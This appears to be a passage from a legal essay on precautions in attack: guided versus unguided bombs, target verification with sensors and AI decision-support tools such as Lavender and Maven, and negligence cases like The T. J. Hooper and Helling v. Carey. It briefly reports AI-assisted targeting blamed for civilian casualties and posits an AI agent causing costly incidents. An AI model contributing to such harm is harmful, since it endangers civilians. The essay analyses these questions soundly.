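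Later work has not moved far from this. Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, reports that scholars largely agree about guided munitions. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, still ties a force's obligations to the information and resources it has at the time. In November 2022, more than eighty states endorsed a political declaration in Dublin, committing themselves to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas, as appropriate, where they may expect civilian harm. The declaration may influence how armies plan attacks on towns, but it is not a treaty and creates no legal duty to buy anything.

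### Unequal armies

Some lawyers think even a duty to use the precise weapons an army already has is unfair. Humanitarian law applies equally to every side, yet a richer army would have to take precautions that its opponent could skip. In 2004, Nathan Canestaro argued that it was illogical to hold the few states with precision weapons to a higher standard. He named the United States, Britain and, to a lesser degree, Russia. Dinstein also saw an unacceptable bias in such claims, which could work for or against the more developed states.

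Suppose two armies are fighting over a town, and each wants to destroy an enemy fuel store near some houses. One has JDAM guidance kits for its bombs, and the other has only unguided bombs. Both have to take all feasible precautions, but only the first can do so by fitting a kit. Whether the law treats them equally depends on whether equality means applying the same rule or requiring the same equipment. Yves Sandoz took the former view at the Naval War College discussion, saying that the principles stay the same and each side has to implement them with the means it has.

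If a fair fight requires equal means, it follows fairly naturally that a state with an air force should not use it against a state without one. Parks recalled that Togo proposed this during the negotiation of Additional Protocol I, but few people would accept it. One could also equalise by letting the better-equipped army take only the precautions its opponent can manage. Civilians would then lose protection because the opponent lacked equipment, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Schmitt made this argument in a 2003 paper, and Quéguiner adopts it.

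The poorer army still may not launch an attack that is indiscriminate or would cause excessive civilian harm. If its bombs are too inaccurate to hit the fuel store without flattening the street, it has to find another way or call off the raid. Markham and Schmitt would give it more latitude under one rule, which forbids attackers to treat several clearly separate targets in a town as one and bomb the whole area. They think this rule binds only a force whose weapons can hit the targets individually. That reading is open to doubt, because the rule as written has no exception for inaccurate weapons.

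The objection has some practical force. Schmitt describes Iraqi forces in 2003 compelling civilians to act as human shields and driving their vehicles next to civilian cars when attack helicopters appeared. Mike Newton, an American army officer at the 2001 discussion, complained that an unethical defender can use the law to constrain an attacker who is trying hard to obey it. This tactic works better when the attacker owes more care. But using human shields is illegal, and under the Protocol one side's violation doesn't release the other from its obligations to civilians. Sandoz thought the answer was to find better ways of reacting to violations, which seems more promising than lowering the standard for everyone.

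### Would a duty hold back better weapons?

If owning precise weapons brings stricter duties, a state might avoid those duties by keeping its cheap, inaccurate bombs and not developing better ones. This worry arises only if the law requires states to use the precise weapons they have but does not require them to acquire any, which is Quéguiner's view. If states also had to acquire precise weapons, they would gain nothing by choosing not to develop them.

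Quéguiner answers that the benefits of precision are mainly military, so armies will want the weapons anyway. In the 1944 breakout from Normandy, American aircraft dropped 14,600 bombs on one German division and destroyed 66 tanks and 11 heavy guns, or about 190 bombs for each target destroyed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used 9,800 guided munitions to destroy 2,500 tanks, heavy guns and armoured carriers, or about four for each. Terrain is unlikely to explain a difference of that size, although targets are easier to find in the desert than in Normandy's hedgerows.

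Air Force Magazine's *The State of Precision Engagement* (2000) judged that NATO leaders would probably not have attempted the 1999 Kosovo campaign without confidence in guided weapons. The US Air Force was by then planning more precise, lighter and less expensive weapons, so criticism of the bombing had evidently not deterred it.

The military case for precise weapons has not always seemed so clear. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, concluded that data from the 1991 Gulf War did not show that more expensive aircraft were generally more capable than cheaper ones. In *GAO Launches a Dud*, Correll complained that the report gave the same impression of guided munitions, and said it was hard to imagine worse military advice. The United States went on buying guided munitions despite the dispute.

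Quéguiner's answer would be weaker for equipment that only protected civilians, because a state would gain no military advantage by developing it and would take on a new duty once it had. Guided bombs do offer a military advantage, since their accuracy helps destroy targets as well as spare civilians.

### Scarce bombs and expensive bombs

A commander who has guided bombs may still have good reason not to use them. Schmitt expects a wise commander to consider how long and intense the war may be before choosing a weapon. Lucas treats this as part of availability, so a bomb may count as available for an isolated raid but not for an early attack in a long campaign. He also mentions environmental disruption and enemy jamming, either of which can make a guided weapon a poor choice even when stocks are ample.

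Suppose a squadron has 40 laser-guided bombs, expects no more for a month, and is due to support an assault on a city soon. Today's target is a radar station in empty desert. An unguided bomb endangers no civilians there, and using one saves a guided bomb for the city, where it could protect them. If the radar were on the roof of a block of flats, there would be a stronger case for using a guided bomb now, because the residents are in danger today and the assault might never happen. Schmitt would keep laser-guided bombs for attacks in which they significantly reduce civilian harm, and use the more plentiful JDAMs elsewhere.

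Conserving guided bombs can therefore be humane, but it can also become an excuse for not using them. The law lets a government buy only 40, and a government with so few will nearly always be short of them, so its freedom to decide how many to buy weakens its duty to use them.

Schmitt finds no basis in humanitarian law for counting a weapon's price when deciding what is feasible, so on his view a commander who has both guided and unguided bombs can't choose the unguided ones to save money. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, the cost of a precaution counts directly. Dinstein seems to disagree with Schmitt, since he writes that nobody has to use expensive "smart bombs" where cheaper "dumb bombs" will do. If "will do" means only that the cheaper bomb will destroy the target, his remark is hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise civilian harm. If it also means that the cheaper bomb will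 spare civilians as well as the expensive one would, his remark is consistent with Schmitt's view.

Newton gave an example of the second kind from 1999, when NATO wanted to destroy a Yugoslav police station with four-storey blocks of flats on either side. An attack from east to west would have put the flats in the line of any bomb that fell short or long, so the aircraft attacked from north to south with unguided 500-pound bombs. By Newton's account, the bombs wrecked the station and left craters in the road in front and the car park behind, but didn't break the neighbours' windows. This shows that choosing the direction of attack carefully can partly substitute for a guidance kit, though one good result doesn't prove that the choice was sound.

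Cost still affects the decision indirectly. Armies tend to hold few of a weapon because it is expensive, and commanders then save it because it is scarce. Under Schmitt's approach, scarcity may be a good reason not to use the weapon, but expense is a bad one. An investigator would often struggle to tell which reason moved the commander.

### What a lower price changes

At $20,000 each, 500 JDAM kits cost $10 million, which is little by military standards. On Infeld's view, the low price doesn't change the law, because attackers could already choose any weapon within the limits of proportionality when kits cost more. Belt can cite more state practice as more air forces can afford guidance, but a state's decision to buy something because it is cheap and effective is little evidence of what that state thinks the law requires. The Australian commander still has discretion over which weapon to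 use, but fewer good reasons to choose the unguided bomb.

In Schmitt and Quéguiner's view, the price of guidance kits strongly affects whether an army must use them, but not whether a state must buy them. Once an army has plenty of kits, a commander can no longer cite a shortage, and dropping an unguided bomb near houses becomes hard to justify. But a state that has bought no kits is free to go without them whether they cost $20,000 or $2 million. This result is uncomfortable because a wealthy state that refuses to buy kits escapes a duty that its poorer neighbour takes on by buying them.

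The ban on indiscriminate weapons may eventually reduce the discomfort. Schmitt thinks a weapon as inaccurate as a B-17's bombs would surely count as indiscriminate today, though nobody thought so in 1944. Markham and Schmitt find it plausible that all unguided air-dropped bombs could one day count as indiscriminate too. An air force with only unguided bombs would then have to acquire guided ones or stop bombing. This would come close to a duty to acquire more precise weapons, but it is a prediction, and modern unguided bombs are far more accurate than those of the 1940s.

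### What courts have decided

No international court appears to have found a breach of Article 57 just because an attacker had a more precise weapon and didn't use it. The closest ruling that Markham and Schmitt cite is the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2007 judgment against Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader. The judges held that firing unguided rockets, which scatter widely, at a densely populated civilian area was an indiscriminate attack. They could reach that conclusion without asking whether his forces had a more precise weapon.

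In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after Russian aircraft dropped heavy unguided bombs on a Chechen village that had not been evacuated. The choice of weapon was central to the decision, but the court also criticised the planning as a whole. It applied human rights law, judged the operation by law enforcement standards, and did not decide what Article 57 requires of an army at war.

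NATO's 1999 campaign might have produced a clearer answer, since about two-thirds of the munitions were unguided. ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* asked whether credible information tended to show that individuals might have committed crimes within the tribunal's jurisdiction. It recommended against any investigation, on the ground that either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she would not open one.

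That outcome is weak support for the view that unguided bombs were acceptable, because a state can fail to take a feasible precaution without anyone committing a crime. Campaign-wide percentages can't settle the matter either way, because attackers must take feasible precautions in each attack, as a Lawfare article on the Kosovo bombing stresses. A claimant would need to know which weapons the squadron had that day, what the commander was saving them for and what the planners expected each bomb to do. Marchant, who studied mistaken attacks by American, British and German forces, found that states keep much of this kind of information secret.

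## Whether better sensors and AI change what must be checked before an attack

An accurate bomb doesn't protect civilians if the planners have picked the wrong building. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, cites the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999 after mistaking it for another building. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is meant to prevent such mistakes. What an army must do to meet that duty depends partly on its sensors, and increasingly on its software.

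### Waiting for the satellite

Suppose an army has a report that a barn outside a village holds rockets, and a satellite that could photograph the barn will pass over in three hours. Must the army wait for the picture? Schmitt's answer to the general question is "not necessarily". It depends on the usual factors, chiefly the delay, the remaining doubt and the other demands on the satellite. If the enemy is already loading the rockets onto launchers, three hours is too long. If the only doubt is about what is inside the barn, a picture of the roof may not help much, even if the army has time to wait.

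Quéguiner agrees that no army has to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. But his demand that attackers systematically use the most effective means reasonably available seems stricter than Schmitt's approach when planners are already fairly sure and a satellite is idle. "Systematically" suggests they should look anyway, while Schmitt would probably let them skip a picture that was unlikely to change their minds. When the planners are in real doubt, the two writers agree much more closely. In a passage Wolf quotes, the Yugoslavia tribunal said that a commander must direct forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. This supports a duty to use sensors the army already has, but it's hard to read "available" as covering sensors it would first have to buy.

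Good sensors can still fail to establish who is being attacked. Quéguiner describes American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003 that relied on intercepting satellite phones. This could locate a phone, but the leader might have given it to somebody else. American forces may also have compared voices with a database, and they reportedly used informants. Quéguiner accepts that such checks could have satisfied the duty to verify the target if they had been reliable, but apparently they were not. In his view, an army that attacks a particular person needs to know for certain that person's name and function.

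### When the tools stop working

In the 2025 essay *The Law of Armed Conflict*, Blank asks what happens when an army loses its sensors. An enemy that can jam satellite navigation or cut off drone video has good reason to do so. The US Army's artillery school has put new emphasis on maps and hand calculation, partly because cyberattacks disabled automated systems in Ukraine.

According to Blank, the duty to verify still applies during jamming, but what it involves changes. The commander has to look for other ways to check, such as questioning people who have recently left the village, just as they would if a dust storm had grounded the drones. A commander who attacks without reasonable grounds cannot defend the attack by saying that a working drone would have settled the matter.

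Blank worries that lawyers and soldiers have come to confuse the legal rule with the technology they use to meet it. During two decades of fighting insurgents, American and allied forces often worked under policy limits stricter than the law, and drones, guided bombs and software for estimating civilian harm made many of those limits possible. Soldiers then began to think the law required those limits. Blank quotes the scholar Camilla Cooper, who thinks commanders have relied on preset approval levels in place of the proportionality assessment for so long that many lack the training to make that assessment themselves.

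If those commanders lose the software, they may apply the rule superficially or decide that it makes no sense in a war against a well-equipped enemy. Either way, civilians lose protection. Blank also expects that the public, which has heard armies advertise their precision for years, won't easily accept that the law permits less precision when the satellites are down.

Blank writes that a state has no additional obligations because of its capabilities, but also that an army with persistent surveillance could feasibly use it to check a target. These claims are in some tension, but they fit together on Sandoz's view that the rule is the same for everyone and each side carries it out with the means it has. On that reading, an army with a new sensor must do more to check a target. The requirement falls again if the sensor fails, but the army must always reasonably believe that the target is military.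 Similarly, a pharmacy whose monitor crashed for a week couldn't be at fault for not using it, but might have to ask pharmacists to read more orders by hand.

### AI that proposes targets

AI decision-support systems analyse large amounts of data and give recommendations, such as what to target, to a person who makes the final decision. The best-known public account of one is +972 Magazine's April 2024 article about Israeli operations in Gaza. According to the article, a system called Lavender rated nearly every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A human reportedly checked only that the target was male, and a second system, Where's Daddy?, then alerted operators when he reached home. The account's accuracy is disputed, and Israel has responded that the targeting process must be considered as a whole, including the usual verification of targets. Wolf uses the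 account as an illustration without assuming it is true.

He divides the process into stages, each of which can put a civilian on the list by mistake:

- **Legal qualification.** The army decides which classes of people or objects it may lawfully attack. Armies appear to do this without AI so far, so the ordinary precautions apply.
- **Choice of method.** The army decides whether people will sort targets from civilians alone or with software. If people working alone are slower but make fewer mistakes, choosing them is a possible precaution.
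- **Choice of features.** The army decides which signs count as evidence that someone is a target, and how many of them are enough. It can measure the resulting errors, look for better signs or raise the threshold.
- **Classification.** The software applies those signs and a person accepts or rejects the result. Precautions include fixing software faults and giving reviewers enough time, training and information.
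- **Identification and location.** The army has to establish that the person at a certain address is the person on the list. It faces the same choices again, for example over how closely a face must match a photograph.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because otherwise an army could qualify its targets carefully and then lawfully undo that work by identifying them carelessly. This seems right, and it means an army can't meet the whole duty by having somebody approve each name at the end.

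Choosing the features is the hardest stage. A uniform is a good sign that someone is a soldier, but many armed groups don't wear one. Israel reportedly used signs such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, though many civilians do one or the other. Combining many weak signs helps, but it can miss real targets. In one of Wolf's invented examples, 99% of the people who show every sign are targets, but half of the real targets don't show every sign. If the army lowers the threshold to flag more of them, it also flags more civilians.

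### Testing the tool

The first precaution Wolf proposes at this stage is to find out how often the chosen signs lead to mistakes. That figure is needed to judge whether further precautions are worth the military disadvantage. If 20% of proposed targets are civilians, halving the error rate removes 100 civilians from a list of 1,000 names. If the rate is 1%, halving it removes five. A week's delay might be reasonable in the first case but hard to justify in the second.

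It also matters which error rate the army measures. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" both for the share of civilians whom the software wrongly selects and for the share of selected people who are civilians. These can be very different. In a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are fighters, the software might select 900 of the fighters and wrongly select only 1% of the 99,000 civilians. That 1% is 990 people, so more than half of the people on the list are civilians. If half of those 990 are female and a reviewer removes them, civilians still make up more than a third of the list.

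Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armies are adopting AI systems faster than anyone can test them. Simulations give only a partial picture, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. The organisation also rejects trying a system in combat and withdrawing it if it performs badly, because the trial is on real people. It wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system.

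The moratorium is a proposed new policy, but the existing duty to verify targets already implies a need for testing. An attacker who relies on a tool to verify targets has to know roughly how reliable the tool is, or the attacker has verified very little. Armies could object that testing takes time and that the duty requires only what is feasible. That may excuse an incomplete test in an emergency, but it's much less convincing for a system that has been proposing targets for months, since somebody could have checked a sample of its results in that time.

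A duty to use a fallible tool therefore includes a duty to test it, in war and elsewhere. If the pharmacy chain switched on its monitor and told pharmacists to stop checking orders, the chain would need to know that the monitor misses about one dangerous order in ten, and preferably which kinds.

### Human judgment and numerical thresholds

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, thinks that people who tolerate mistakes in decision-support software because a human will correct them, as many do, underestimate how the software affects that human. A commander who receives many confident recommendations may come to rely on them and gradually lose the capacity for independent judgment. Dorsey is most concerned about proportionality, which she fears commanders will treat as a calculation, overlooking whatever the software doesn't count.

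Human Rights Watch adds that the person who has to act on a result may not be able to tell that it is unreliable. In the town with 1,000 fighters, the reviewer sees a name and a high score, and the screen may not show that most of the names are wrong. Telling the reviewer to exercise judgment won't help much unless the reviewer also has some independent information.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, is less worried about defining legal terms with numbers. Software needs precise parameters, so he expects armies that use it to define vague legal terms numerically, including "feasible". An army might decide that a precaution is not feasible if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and would put the army at a serious military disadvantage. Vestner expects armies to apply the same definitions when they aren't using AI, because one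 set is simpler than two. If allies agree on common figures, the law could become clearer for everyone.

Clear figures would let an investigator check whether the commander followed them, which is difficult with a phrase like "common sense and good faith". But 20% is still somebody's judgment, and it may be a bad one. Suppose two precautions would burden the military equally. One has a 15% chance of saving 100 people, or 15 on average, and the other has a 25% chance of saving one person. A 20% threshold would reject the first and keep the second. A better formula could count the expected number of lives saved, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to soldiers, or how many hours of delay, to accept to save a civilian life. Numbers can make that decision visible, but it remains a judgment. I expect Vestner's prediction to hold for armies' internal procedures well before it holds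 for the law.

### Using the tool to go faster

Armies value these systems largely for their speed. According to Human Rights Watch, promoters of ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025, said it could shorten the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. In the American-led campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's Claude language model, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's pace. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties.

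Speed can protect civilians. A commander who acts on information ten minutes old is less likely to hit a family that has just moved in than one who acts on yesterday's. The danger comes when the army uses all the time it has saved to attack more targets. Haste was a problem even before the current systems existed. Quéguiner reports that in Iraq in 2003 the American process for assessing civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets, but worse for targets that appeared suddenly, where the lack of time often led to disproportionate bombing.

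Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The argument is persuasive if one separates urgency caused by the enemy from urgency the army has chosen. When the enemy is loading rockets, the commander can't do much about the deadline. But if software proposes 200 targets a day to five reviewers who each work eight hours, they have twelve minutes per target, and the army could give them more time by adding reviewers or examining fewer targets. The reviewers may have no say in the pace, so responsibility should fall mainly on whoever set it.

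The case is harder when the tool does improve each decision. Suppose an army that used to examine 100 proposed targets a week, ten of them wrong, adopts software that halves the error rate to 5%. It now examines 300 a week, and 15 are wrong. The army checks each attack better than before, but it endangers more civilians. Because the duty to verify applies to each attack separately, the army may have complied with it every time. The broader duty of constant care might still be relevant. The army could reply that a faster campaign will end the war sooner, but it would need evidence for that too.

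This problem also arises with civilian tools. A monitor might raise the level of care at a pharmacy that uses it to catch mistakes pharmacists would have missed, but lower the level of care at one that uses it to justify employing half as many pharmacists.

### Could armies be obliged to use AI?

The argument for a duty starts from the position on guided bombs. If an army already has a system that reduces civilian harm, and using it is practicable and makes military sense, leaving it off looks like omitting a feasible precaution. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives this some support, though he writes mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He denies that the law requires human judgment as such, and argues that the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if humans could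 not meet it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually.

Margulies goes further in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, arguing that "constant care" already requires states to make systematic efforts to reduce civilian harm, including efforts to improve access to technology such as better video and AI. He starts from the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, where the Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role. Margulies places the duty on the state because a planner can't be blamed for lacking better video if poor logistics kept it from the unit.

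Margulies's view comes close to a duty to acquire, which Blank and Quéguiner both reject. One difficulty is that Article 57 requires constant care "in the conduct of military operations", and buying software is not obviously part of conducting an operation. Margulies also concedes that good faith is a relaxed standard and that the efforts it requires vary with a state's resources. His view would be most useful against a state that owned the equipment but left it in a warehouse through neglect, and much harder to use against a state that had considered a particular AI system and decided not to buy it.

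Opponents of a duty to use AI can accept the reasoning about guided bombs but deny that it applies to AI. Armies can measure where a bomb lands, but it's much harder to know whether someone the software selected and an air strike killed was really a fighter. Opponents can also point to Dorsey's concern that the software weakens the human judgment meant to correct it. Jensen's standard doesn't remove this disagreement, because "best" still has to mean best in practice, which is what the two sides dispute.

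The claim therefore depends on a measured improvement in real use. An army would need to compare the system, including the people who review its results, with the method it replaces, on similar targets and under realistic time pressure. It would need to count both the civilians wrongly selected and the total number of attacks. A good laboratory score wouldn't be enough, partly because fighters who learn which signs the software looks for will change their behaviour.

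On the evidence so far, it would be difficult to argue that an army breaks the law by declining to let AI propose its targets. Dorsey accepts that AI can sometimes help protect civilians, citing a 2022 study from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. Margulies cites the same study to argue that planners could use AI to learn more about civilians' daily movements. That is a good reason to try AI, but it doesn't show that fewer civilians die. Wolf notes that reliable, detailed accounts of how armies use these systems are scarce. The evidence that AI has made targeting worse is not strong either, since it rests heavily on disputed reporting and on critics' explanations of particular errors.

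The argument is stronger for software that can only stop an attack. Margulies mentions technology that flags the unexpected presence of civilians at a target site. A false alarm delays the attack or makes the army lose its chance to hit the target. If the software fails to detect someone, the civilians are no worse off than without it, provided that nobody treats the lack of an alert as permission to fire. An army that had this software working on its drones would need a good military reason to switch it off before attacking a building next to a school.

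## How negligence law treats a new safety device

American negligence law is stricter than the law of war with people who lack the right equipment. Under the law of war, an army may have to use the precision weapons it owns but has no clear duty to buy more. The leading negligence case, from 1932, concerns two tugboats that had no working radios when a storm was coming. Later courts have relied on its reasoning when defendants argued that nobody else in their industry took the precaution either.

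### Two tugs and a weather forecast

On 7 March 1928 the tugs T. J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, and headed north, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on 8 March, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge before New York. By noon the next day both were in a gale near Atlantic City, about 50 miles further on, and it was too late to turn back. The last barge in each tow sank on 10 March, after their crews had got off safely. The owners of the coal and the owner of the barges blamed the tugs.

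Four other tugs with similar loads had set out the same afternoon and taken shelter behind the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had picked up radio forecasts of stronger easterly winds. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, found that none of these three would have stopped without the forecasts. He also found nothing in the sky or the barometer that should have alarmed the captains of the Hooper and the Montrose in time. So the claim against those two tugs depended on whether they should have had working radios.

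No statute required the tugs to carry radios. The federal radio law covered only steamers carrying fifty or more people, and it exempted short routes. But Coxe held that the standard for a seaworthy vessel changes as knowledge and equipment improve. One captain testified that 90% of the tugs on the coast had radios, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal and that the owner had a duty to supply effective sets. Both tugs had a radio, but each set belonged to the captain. The Hooper's was practically useless even before the tug left port, and the Montrose's was home-made and ineffective. The captain of the Montrose admitted that he "certainly" would have sheltered if he had heard the forecast, and the captain of the Hooper said "quite likely", so causation was easy to prove.

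The tug owner appealed. Learned Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, agreed with the trial judge, Coxe, that the barges had also been unfit for the voyage, since their pumps failed in weather the barges should have survived. He upheld the finding against the tugs as well, but for a different reason. In a passage that Whitney's *Case brief* reproduces, Hand denied that there was any general custom of equipping tugs with radios, because only one company did it and the others left it to their crews. The judges had much the same evidence, but Coxe counted the tugs that had a radio aboard, while Hand counted the owners who had supplied one.

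Hand's finding would have won the case for the tug owner if reasonable care meant only doing what everyone else does. But Hand held that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care and never the measure of it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable receiver was cheap, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. "Courts must in the end say what is required", he wrote, and some precautions are so important that a court will require them even if the entire industry ignores them.

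The case didn't depend on that last remark, though lawyers often quote it. Some tugs had working radios and some did not, and Hand thought this allowed a court to say that the first group was right and the second too slack. The decision therefore strongly supports requiring a tool that part of an industry already uses, but gives weaker support for requiring one that nobody uses.

Hand wrote that an adequate set "can now be got at small cost" in July 1932, which is a small problem because the tug owner had to be careful by the standards of March 1928, when the storm struck. Coxe had dealt with this more directly, finding that radio was nothing new by 1928 and that the government was already broadcasting forecasts twice a day.

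Custom still matters after this case, though it helps injured people more than defendants. Breaking with custom is strong evidence of negligence. Following it is good evidence of care, but a court can still decide that the whole industry is behind.

### The Hand formula

In his opinion on the tugs, Hand mentions the cost of a radio and the protection it gives, but offers no method for weighing them. He suggested one fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, six barges broke adrift from a New York pier after a deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted mooring lines there. One of the barges, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look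 after her, had left 21 hours before the accident and later invented an excuse.

The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended. Hand wrote that this depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

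Hand put no numbers into the formula. He used it mainly to explain why no general rule could determine when a bargee may go ashore. The danger is greater when a storm is coming or when tugs keep moving the barges about, but "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that somebody should have been aboard during the working hours of daylight, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It left open whether custom might determine the owner's duty at night.

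Taken literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss. That is fine if the precaution removes the whole risk, but few do. The better comparison is a marginal one, between the extra cost of the precaution and the extra expected harm it prevents. On that version, leaving a precaution out is careless if:

cost of the precaution < chance of an incident × loss × share of incidents it stops

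In a hypothetical example, a company runs an AI agent that has a 4% chance each year of causing an incident that would do $300 million of damage. The expected loss is $12 million a year, and a monitor would cost $2 million a year.

- If the monitor stops half of incidents, it saves $6 million a year, and leaving it out is careless.
- If it stops a tenth of them, it saves $1.2 million a year, and leaving it out is not careless.
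- The break-even point is one in six, since a sixth of $12 million is $2 million.

Under the literal version, the company would have been careless in both cases, because $2 million is less than $12 million. It would have had to buy even a nearly useless monitor.

The cost has to include the losses the monitor causes as well as its price. If false alarms delayed customers' work and cost them $5 million a year, the total burden would be $7 million, and a monitor that stopped half of incidents would no longer be worth having. The result also depends heavily on the 4% estimate. Nobody can measure the chance of a kind of incident that has never happened, and two honest experts could easily differ by as much as 4% and 1%. At 1%, the same monitor would save only $1.5 million, less than its $2 million price.

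The formula is a test for courts, and a firm's own calculation may differ. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort law can't give a company a financial reason to avoid losses larger than it could ever pay. Suppose the company in the example is worth only $50 million and has no insurance. It can lose at most $50 million, so a monitor that stops half of incidents saves it just $1 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would leave the monitor off, even though a court would call this careless.

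Suppose the company has installed the monitor that stops 50 of every 100 incidents, and a vendor offers a second one that also costs $2 million a year and would also stop 50 on its own. If 40 of the incidents they would stop are the same, the second monitor stops only 10 more, which is worth $1.2 million a year, and the company can reasonably do without it. If the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, only 25 will be the same, so the second stops 25 more, which is worth $3 million a year, and the company should buy it.

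A tool that overlaps with another is therefore worth less than its own test results suggest. How much less depends on which incidents each tool misses, and two monitors that run on the same AI model may well miss the same ones. But a company with neither monitor can't use the overlap as an excuse, because it needed at least one of them.

### An eye test for younger patients

Doctors used to be an exception to Hand's rule about custom, and in many places still are. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, explains that courts normally considered doctors careful if they followed the profession's usual practice, because laypeople can't easily evaluate technical judgments and a bad outcome might prejudice them. Courts made exceptions when other doctors testified that the usual practice was faulty, or when anyone could recognise the mistake, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient.

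In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State went further. Barbara Helling had first seen two eye specialists in 1959, and for years they blamed her contact lenses for her problems. They first tested her eye pressure in October 1968 and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her side vision. One of the specialists thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had glaucoma, compared with two or three in a hundred older patients.

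The jury found for the specialists, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Hunter (1974) wrote for the majority in *Helling v. Carey* that the test was simple, relatively inexpensive and harmless, and that reasonable care required it whatever the profession usually did. He supported this by quoting Hand's passage about a whole calling that lags in adopting precautions. The court found the specialists negligent as a matter of law, so the new trial had to decide only how much they should pay.

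Three judges agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Justice Utter, who wrote for them, thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call these specialists unreasonable when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. In his view, the court was really choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, which came close to strict liability.

One criticism is that the court looked at the cost of a single test when its reasoning would require thousands. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a test costs $4 and that finding one young patient with glaucoma takes about 25,000 tests, or $100,000. If one healthy patient in fifty has a misleadingly high reading, there will be about 500 false positives for each real case. If each false positive leads to $200 of further tests, the total doubles to $200,000. Many people would still think that a fair price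 for a young woman's sight, so the court may have reached the right result. But it had no figures for false positives, and Hunter wrote only that there was "no doubt" the test could detect the disease.

*Gates v. Jensen*, a similar case five years later, suggests that the matter was less simple. As Horowitz (1979) describes it, the patient's first pressure reading was borderline, and her doctor decided that it was misleading because the procedure had made her tense. There was also evidence that in early glaucoma the pressure can swing from normal to clearly abnormal within 24 hours. A single test could therefore give a false positive or a false negative.

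Another criticism is that the court relied on hindsight. Hunter wrote that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. By the time of the trial everyone knew who that patient was, but the specialists had seen a young woman with sore eyes and a very small chance of glaucoma. But she had come back at least nine times between 1963 and September 1968, so the specialists had many chances to do a quick test. A rule requiring the test for patients whose eye problems don't go away would have been easier to defend than one covering everybody under 40.

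Doctors asked the state legislature to reverse *Helling*. In 1975 it passed a statute requiring a patient to prove that the doctor failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. The original bill had said "practiced" instead of "possessed". Peizer thought the statute was meant to nullify *Helling*, and a legislative committee's report on the bill supports him. But in *Gates v. Jensen* the court held that the new wording was compatible with *Helling*, because a profession can possess the skill to do a test that it doesn't usually do. Justice Dolliver, dissenting on this point, thought the result flatly contradicted what the legislature wanted.

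A second statute, from 1976, referred to a "reasonably prudent" health care provider. Utter (1983), now writing for the court in *Harris v. Groth*, read this as confirming that the profession's practice is only some evidence of reasonable care. He added that, except in unusual circumstances like Helling's, a patient would need an expert to testify that a careful doctor would have done the test. The first statute has changed since 1975, and its text in *RCW 4.24.290* (2023) refers to learning that others in the profession possessed "at that time", which makes it harder to judge a doctor by later knowledge.

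Under the cases that followed Helling, Washington courts can still find a whole profession careless, but they usually want an expert to explain why, which makes such a finding harder to reach. This precaution is sensible for AI tools, because a court that sees one incident and one monitor that would have stopped it is in much the same position as the Helling court.

### A new device brings new things to get wrong

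A safety device can also create new ways to be careless. *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988), by the American legal scholar Mark Grady, distinguishes durable precautions, which last once taken, from those people have to repeat. Buying a radio is a durable precaution, but its owner also has to keep it in order and listen to every forecast. New technology tends to require many such repeated acts, and people inevitably forget some. Courts rarely accept this as an excuse, so a device can make an activity much safer and still lead to more negligence claims.

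Before dialysis machines existed, for example, a patient whose kidneys failed usually died, and nobody could blame the doctor. Once hospitals had the machines, staff had to check the settings, clean the equipment and watch the patient, and a lapse in any of these could be negligent. Hardly anyone would conclude that hospitals should therefore have gone without dialysis.

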